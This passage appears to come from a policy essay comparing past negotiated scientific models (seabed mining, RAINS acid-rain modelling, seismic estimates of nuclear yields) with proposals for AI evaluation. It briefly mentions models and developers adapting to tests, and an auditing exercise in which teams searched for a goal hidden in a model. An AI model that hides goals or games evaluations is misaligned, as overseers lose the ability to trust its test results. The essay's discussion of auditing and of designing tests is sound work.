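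Several other countries with mining interests also stayed out, which left two competing sets of legal rules for seabed mining (Broadus and Hoagland, 1984). In 1994 governments agreed to change the treaty's mining rules and drop the detailed payment terms. According to the Institute of Global Politics, the United States has never ratified the treaty.

The model succeeded as an aid to bargaining, but no company ever paid under the terms Koh negotiated, so nobody found out whether the model would still have been accepted once a company's bill depended on it. The most detailed accounts also come from people who built or used it, and at least one senior delegate was less enthusiastic. Paul Engo of Cameroon, who chaired the committee on the seabed, complained in 1978 that models were gaining too much influence over the talks.

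The payment question is open again. A briefing from the International Seabed Authority (2022) lists a 2019 MIT study that compared four economic models of nodule mining. In late 2023, governments were still negotiating over royalties and how to review the payment system later, according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 30 October* (2023).

### Acid rain and the soil it falls on

European governments have based obligations on a shared model. Sulphur dioxide from power stations drifts across borders and falls as acid rain, which kills fish and damages forests. In 1985, 21 countries agreed to cut their sulphur emissions by 30 percent each, but they did so without an integrated model, according to *Use of the RAINS model in acid rain negotiations in Europe*.

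An equal cut is simple, but some soils can neutralise far more acid than others, so scientists mapped critical loads. AirClim's *The Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution* defines a critical load as the highest yearly deposition unlikely to harm an ecosystem in the long term. Critical loads are high for limestone soils and low for granite soils.

The RAINS model combined these maps with estimates of where each country's pollution landed and what it would cost to reduce. The International Institute for Applied Systems Analysis (IIASA), a research institute near Vienna, began to develop it in 1983. The basic calculation for any place is:

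Deposition = Σ (each country's emissions × the share that lands there)

Suppose two countries each emit 100 units of sulphur. A forest receives 30 percent of the first country's emissions and 10 percent of the second's, or 40 units in total, and its critical load is 16. If both countries cut their emissions by 60 percent, the forest receives 0.3 × 40 + 0.1 × 40 = 16 units. If the first country cuts 80 percent and the second cuts nothing, it receives 0.3 × 20 + 0.1 × 100, which is also 16. If each unit cut costs $1 million, the equal cut costs $120 million and the targeted one $80 million. But under the targeted cut, the first country pays $80 million instead of $60 million, and the second pays nothing.

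Negotiators faced the same problem on a larger scale. *How Science and Policy Combined to Combat Air Pollution Problems* (Hordijk and Amann, 2007) reports that the negotiators had been planning a uniform cut of 60 percent and took time to accept unequal cuts, which can look unfair and distort competition. In 1992 they asked IIASA to analyse several options. One would reduce the share of ecosystems receiving too much sulphur from 30 percent to 7 percent. With minor changes, this option became the basis of a treaty signed in 1994 and saved several billion euros a year compared with the uniform cut.

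Hordijk and Amann attribute the acceptance of RAINS partly to IIASA's position. Scientific organisations from both East and West funded the institute, and its researchers came from many countries, so nobody could dismiss the model as Swedish or Russian. IIASA also reviewed the input data with individual governments and put it online. Governments could also pay for their own checks, as Britain's environment department did when it funded *From Economic Activities to Critical Load Exceedances in Europe* (2001), an analysis of the model's uncertainty by Suutari, Amann and colleagues.

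The structure of the 1994 treaty probably helped as well. It set a fixed ceiling in tonnes on each country's emissions, so when IIASA improved the model, no country's obligations changed until governments negotiated again. Governments used later versions of the model to negotiate a broader treaty in 1999 and its revision in 2012, according to IIASA's *Convention on Long-range Transboundary Air Pollution*. Farm negotiators had put the formula itself into their treaty, so any correction would have changed governments' obligations.

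Hordijk and Amann both led work on the RAINS model, so they have an interest in its reputation. They report that Europe's sulphur dioxide emissions fell by more than 60 percent in 20 years, but in a chart they attribute part of the reduction to changes in how Europe produced and used energy. So the model deserves more credit for how governments divided the cuts than for the whole fall in emissions.

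### How large was the explosion?

The United States and the Soviet Union had a harder problem, because each suspected the other of cheating. In 1974 they agreed not to test nuclear weapons underground with a yield above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tons of TNT. They had to estimate the yield of each other's tests from the seismic waves that reached distant stations. A larger explosion produces a higher magnitude, but the relationship depends on the rock. Seismologists later arrived at approximately these formulas for the main test sites:

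Nevada: magnitude = 3.92 + 0.81 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

Semipalatinsk, Kazakhstan: magnitude = 4.45 + 0.75 × log₁₀(yield in kilotons)

A 150-kiloton explosion would register a seismic magnitude of about 5.7 in Nevada and 6.1 in Kazakhstan, because the hotter rock deep under Nevada absorbs more of the energy. An analyst who applied the Nevada formula to the Soviet explosion would estimate its yield at more than 450 kilotons, three times the 150-kiloton limit.

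American officials knew about this difference and corrected for it, but they disagreed with many academic seismologists over how large the correction should be. In the mid-1980s the Reagan administration said the Soviet Union had probably broken the limit. Critics replied that the administration was still overestimating Soviet yields, and in 1986 the CIA lowered its own estimates. Random error also made accusations easier, because even if the estimates were right on average, about half of the tests a country conducted exactly at the limit would look like violations.

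The treaty contained a remedy: the two governments promised to tell each other the yields of some past tests, which would have let each calibrate its formula for the other's site. But they would exchange these figures only after ratification, and Washington did not want to ratify until it had better ways to check Soviet yields.

They also disagreed about the method. The United States wanted to lower a cable into a hole near the bomb and time how quickly the shock wave crushed it, while the Soviet Union preferred seismic measurements. They tried both in the Joint Verification Experiment of 1988. Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada that August, and American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk in September. For the Soviet explosion, estimates from distant seismic stations were close to the on-site measurements.

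In 1990 the two governments agreed on a protocol that allowed both methods, and the treaty came into force that December. Better relations under Mikhail Gorbachev surely helped, and we can't separate their effect from that of the experiment. The protocol also had few opportunities to fail, because the Soviet Union had carried out its last nuclear test that October.

### Conditions with exceptions

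Four conditions recur in these cases, though none of them guarantees acceptance and at least one was not strictly necessary.

| Condition | Where it helped | Counterexample |
|---|---|---|
| Independence from the parties | Scientists from East and West built RAINS | Delegates accepted the seabed model although Washington had paid for it |
| Inspection by all sides | The MIT team explained its assumptions to every delegation | The World Bank published the method and data of Doing Business, but outsiders could not see the tampering |
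| Joint calibration | Both superpowers measured the same explosions | A Detroit union's prices nearly matched the official ones once it used the same methods, but unions still attacked the index |
| Agreed revision | European governments used updated versions of RAINS in later treaties | The US government regularly raised its limits on computer speed, but specialists came to see the measure as invalid |

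In the seabed talks, delegates could question the model's builders and change its assumptions, so they had less need to trust its American sponsors. This seems to have partly made up for the model's lack of independence. The advisory councils that the Bureau of Labor Statistics set up in 1947 may have worked similarly.

Samarasan (1990), in *Negotiation as Discovery and Design*, says that the parties should accept the use of models, understand them to some degree and feel that they own the process. He wants negotiators to help build the models. Nyhart and Samarasan (1987), in *The Elements of Negotiation Management*, also prefer joint model-building but present it as a hypothesis to test. The seabed model is evidence that negotiators can accept a model that others built if they can use it to answer their own questions.

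Calibration worked best where there was a correct answer. A bomb has a yield, and better instruments can measure it more accurately. But unions and the Bureau could agree on the price of milk in Detroit and still disagree about whether the cost of moving house belonged in the index.

These three cases are all successes of a kind, and a fuller study would also need to count the models that negotiators ignored. Some official models have damaged trust. *Misunderstanding Models* (2010) reports that people lost confidence in the US Environmental Protection Agency after critics questioned whether one of its health models was cautious enough.

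### Tests with an expiry date

Several proposals would build revision into AI oversight from the start. Urs Gasser, Viktor Mayer-Schönberger and Fabienne Marco argue in *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap* (Issues in Science and Technology, 2026) that AI tests lose their value because developers and models adapt to them. They want regulators to keep checking whether a test still tracks what it should, and they want every major evaluation framework to expire unless it is revalidated. Warning signs would include a sudden rise to near-perfect scores, or better scores without better results in real use.

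One proposed approach, called governing by learning, includes a principle of reflexive oversight. Regulators would rely less on fixed numbers and more on a procedure for deciding what counts as evidence of harm and who may raise a complaint. One example cited is the US Food and Drug Administration, which asks makers of AI medical devices to submit a plan for future changes. In the plan, the company specifies in advance what it may modify and how it will check the result.

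This proposal comes close to the agreed revision that worked for acid rain, and the medical plans are a good model because a company knows the procedure before it makes a change. But the proposal overstates how fast tests fail. It states that AI models adapt while they are being evaluated, whereas a released model's parameters normally stay fixed during a test. The adaptation mostly happens when developers train the next version, which gives regulators at least some time to respond.

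An expiry date also requires a fallback in case nobody agrees on a replacement test. Developers gain by delaying the talks if the duty lapses, and the expiry date achieves nothing if the old test stays in force. One option is a cruder measure such as training compute, which neither side likes much but both can calculate.

### Several measures at once

Gasser and his co-authors also want regulators to use several measures that constrain one another instead of a single score. Several measures are harder to game, but someone still has to decide how to combine the results. Suppose a regulator uses ten independent tests, and a harmless model has a 5 percent chance of failing each one, while a dangerous model has an 80 percent chance.

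| Rule for imposing a duty | Harmless models covered | Dangerous models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Fails at least one test | 40% | Nearly 100% |
| Fails at least three tests | 1% | Nearly 100% |
| Fails all ten tests | Nearly 0% | 11% |

The middle rule does best in the table, but real tests are rarely independent. If all ten use similar questions, training a model to pass one may help it pass the others. A model may also be dangerous in only one respect, such as its knowledge of viruses, and the middle rule would miss it. Developers and safety advocates would probably argue about the rule much as hospitals would argue about weights.

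### Rights to keep testing

*The Law of Evaluation* (Ho, Martin and Tagal, 2026) describes how a law school with experts in AI governance nearly signed a licence that prohibited any "test or review" of an AI product. The vendor removed the restriction after last-minute negotiations, so the clause may have been only standard wording.

Ho and his co-authors want organisations to evaluate AI throughout its use, through pilots, randomised trials and regular quality checks. They argue that American law already provides much of the authority for this. Federal agencies must test high-impact AI under realistic conditions before using it, have an independent reviewer within the agency assess its likely effects, and monitor it afterwards. They also can't sign contracts that would prevent this testing.

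Procurement is a practical way to secure inspection, because a large customer can refuse to buy from a company that forbids it. It also gives evaluators a better comparison than a benchmark does. For example, an agency could randomly assign some benefit claims to staff who use an AI system and others to staff who don't, then check which group made fewer mistakes.

The approach works less well for the most dangerous capabilities. Nobody can run a randomised trial of whether a model helps terrorists, and people who might misuse the model won't report their results. Ho and colleagues see independence and funding as the main obstacles. A reviewer inside an agency works for the organisation that chose the system, just as the auditors in the White House accord will work for the companies that hire them.

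### Could rivals test together?

National AI institutes have already run joint tests. In their first exercise, in November 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts tested Meta's Llama 3.1. A later exercise covered two models in ten languages, using more than 6,000 newly translated prompts. The testers found that the models' safeguards varied in strength between languages and that automated graders sometimes disagreed with human reviewers.

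These results are useful for calibration because they exposed differences that a single institute working in English would have missed. But the institutes' network began with nine countries and the European Union, and China was not a member. Agreement among friendly governments is a much weaker test than the one the United States and the Soviet Union set themselves in 1988.

A closer equivalent would have American and Chinese testers both use both sets of methods to examine one leading model from each country. Access would be a problem because Americans can download many Chinese models and inspect them closely, whereas the leading American models are closed. A Chinese institute would have little reason to accept American results if it could only send questions to the American model over the internet.

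Testers also have nothing like a bomb with a known yield. As a partial substitute, researchers could train a hidden ability or goal into a model and see whether others can find it. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, three of four teams found a goal that their colleagues had hidden in a model. The fourth team, which failed, had no access to the model's parameters or training data. Rival governments could use the same exercise to check each other's methods before arguing about a real model.

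AI institutes would need to use different tools as well as different people. Gasser and his co-authors recall that the Hubble Space Telescope took blurred pictures because engineers had checked its mirror with a badly calibrated instrument. More checks with that instrument would only have repeated the error. If every AI institute used the same software, their results could agree because they all contained the same error.

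Even a successful joint test would have the limit Sebenius described. Two governments might agree that a model can help someone attack a power grid and still disagree about whether a company should be free to release it.

### Secret questions and open inspection

Testers often keep their questions secret so that developers can't train models on the answers. But a developer that fails a secret test can't check whether the questions were fair, and a rival government has even less reason to trust the test. In the seabed talks, by contrast, everyone could examine the model, but the results for draft compromises went only to Koh's group, so delegations could consider an awkward proposal without defending it in public.

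A cable placed near a nuclear explosion to measure its yield could also reveal details of the weapon's design, so the 1990 protocol on nuclear testing allowed equipment that blocked that information while letting the yield measurement through. AI testers could similarly let experts from each side read the test questions in a secure room, if the experts agreed not to pass them to anyone who trains models.

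Testers could also reveal questions after use. A tester with 1,000 secret questions could publish 200 after each round and write 200 new ones. Developers could challenge the published questions, and a regulator could correct the scores if enough of them turned out to be wrong. Before each round, the tester could publish a digital fingerprint of the full set, which would later prove that nobody had swapped questions to get a particular result.

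Each of these solutions has a drawback. Experts may leak what they read, and hard questions are expensive to replace. Some questions should never become public, since a good test of whether a model can help make a virus may contain dangerous information. Acceptance of those tests has to depend more on independence, because most of the people bound by the result will never see the questions.

### Changing the test without changing the deal

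Companies need to know what the law requires before they spend months training a model, but a test that stays the same long enough to give them that certainty may stop working. Nyhart and Dauer (1986), in *A Preliminary Analysis of the Uses of Scientific Models in Dispute Prevention*, describe the same trade-off in what they call an ordained model, which the parties accept as neutral at the start. It settles later disputes quickly and conclusively, but it locks in facts and interests that may keep changing.

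Under the acid-rain treaties, scientists could revise the model at any time, but countries' duties stayed fixed until the next negotiation. AI regulators could adopt the same arrangement, but they would need to renegotiate more often. Governments took five years to move from the sulphur treaty to the 1999 treaty and another 13 to revise that one, whereas AI scores on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles rose from under 10 percent to over 60 percent within 2026.

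A regulator could instead publish a new edition of its tests every six months and judge each model by the edition in force when its developer gave notice of the training run. The developer would know its obligations in advance, and a later edition would apply only to later models. The public would bear the remaining risk, because a model that passed the old edition might fail the new one after millions of people had started using it. The regulator would therefore need the power to reopen a case when new evidence showed serious danger, and developers would want "serious" to be defined narrowly.
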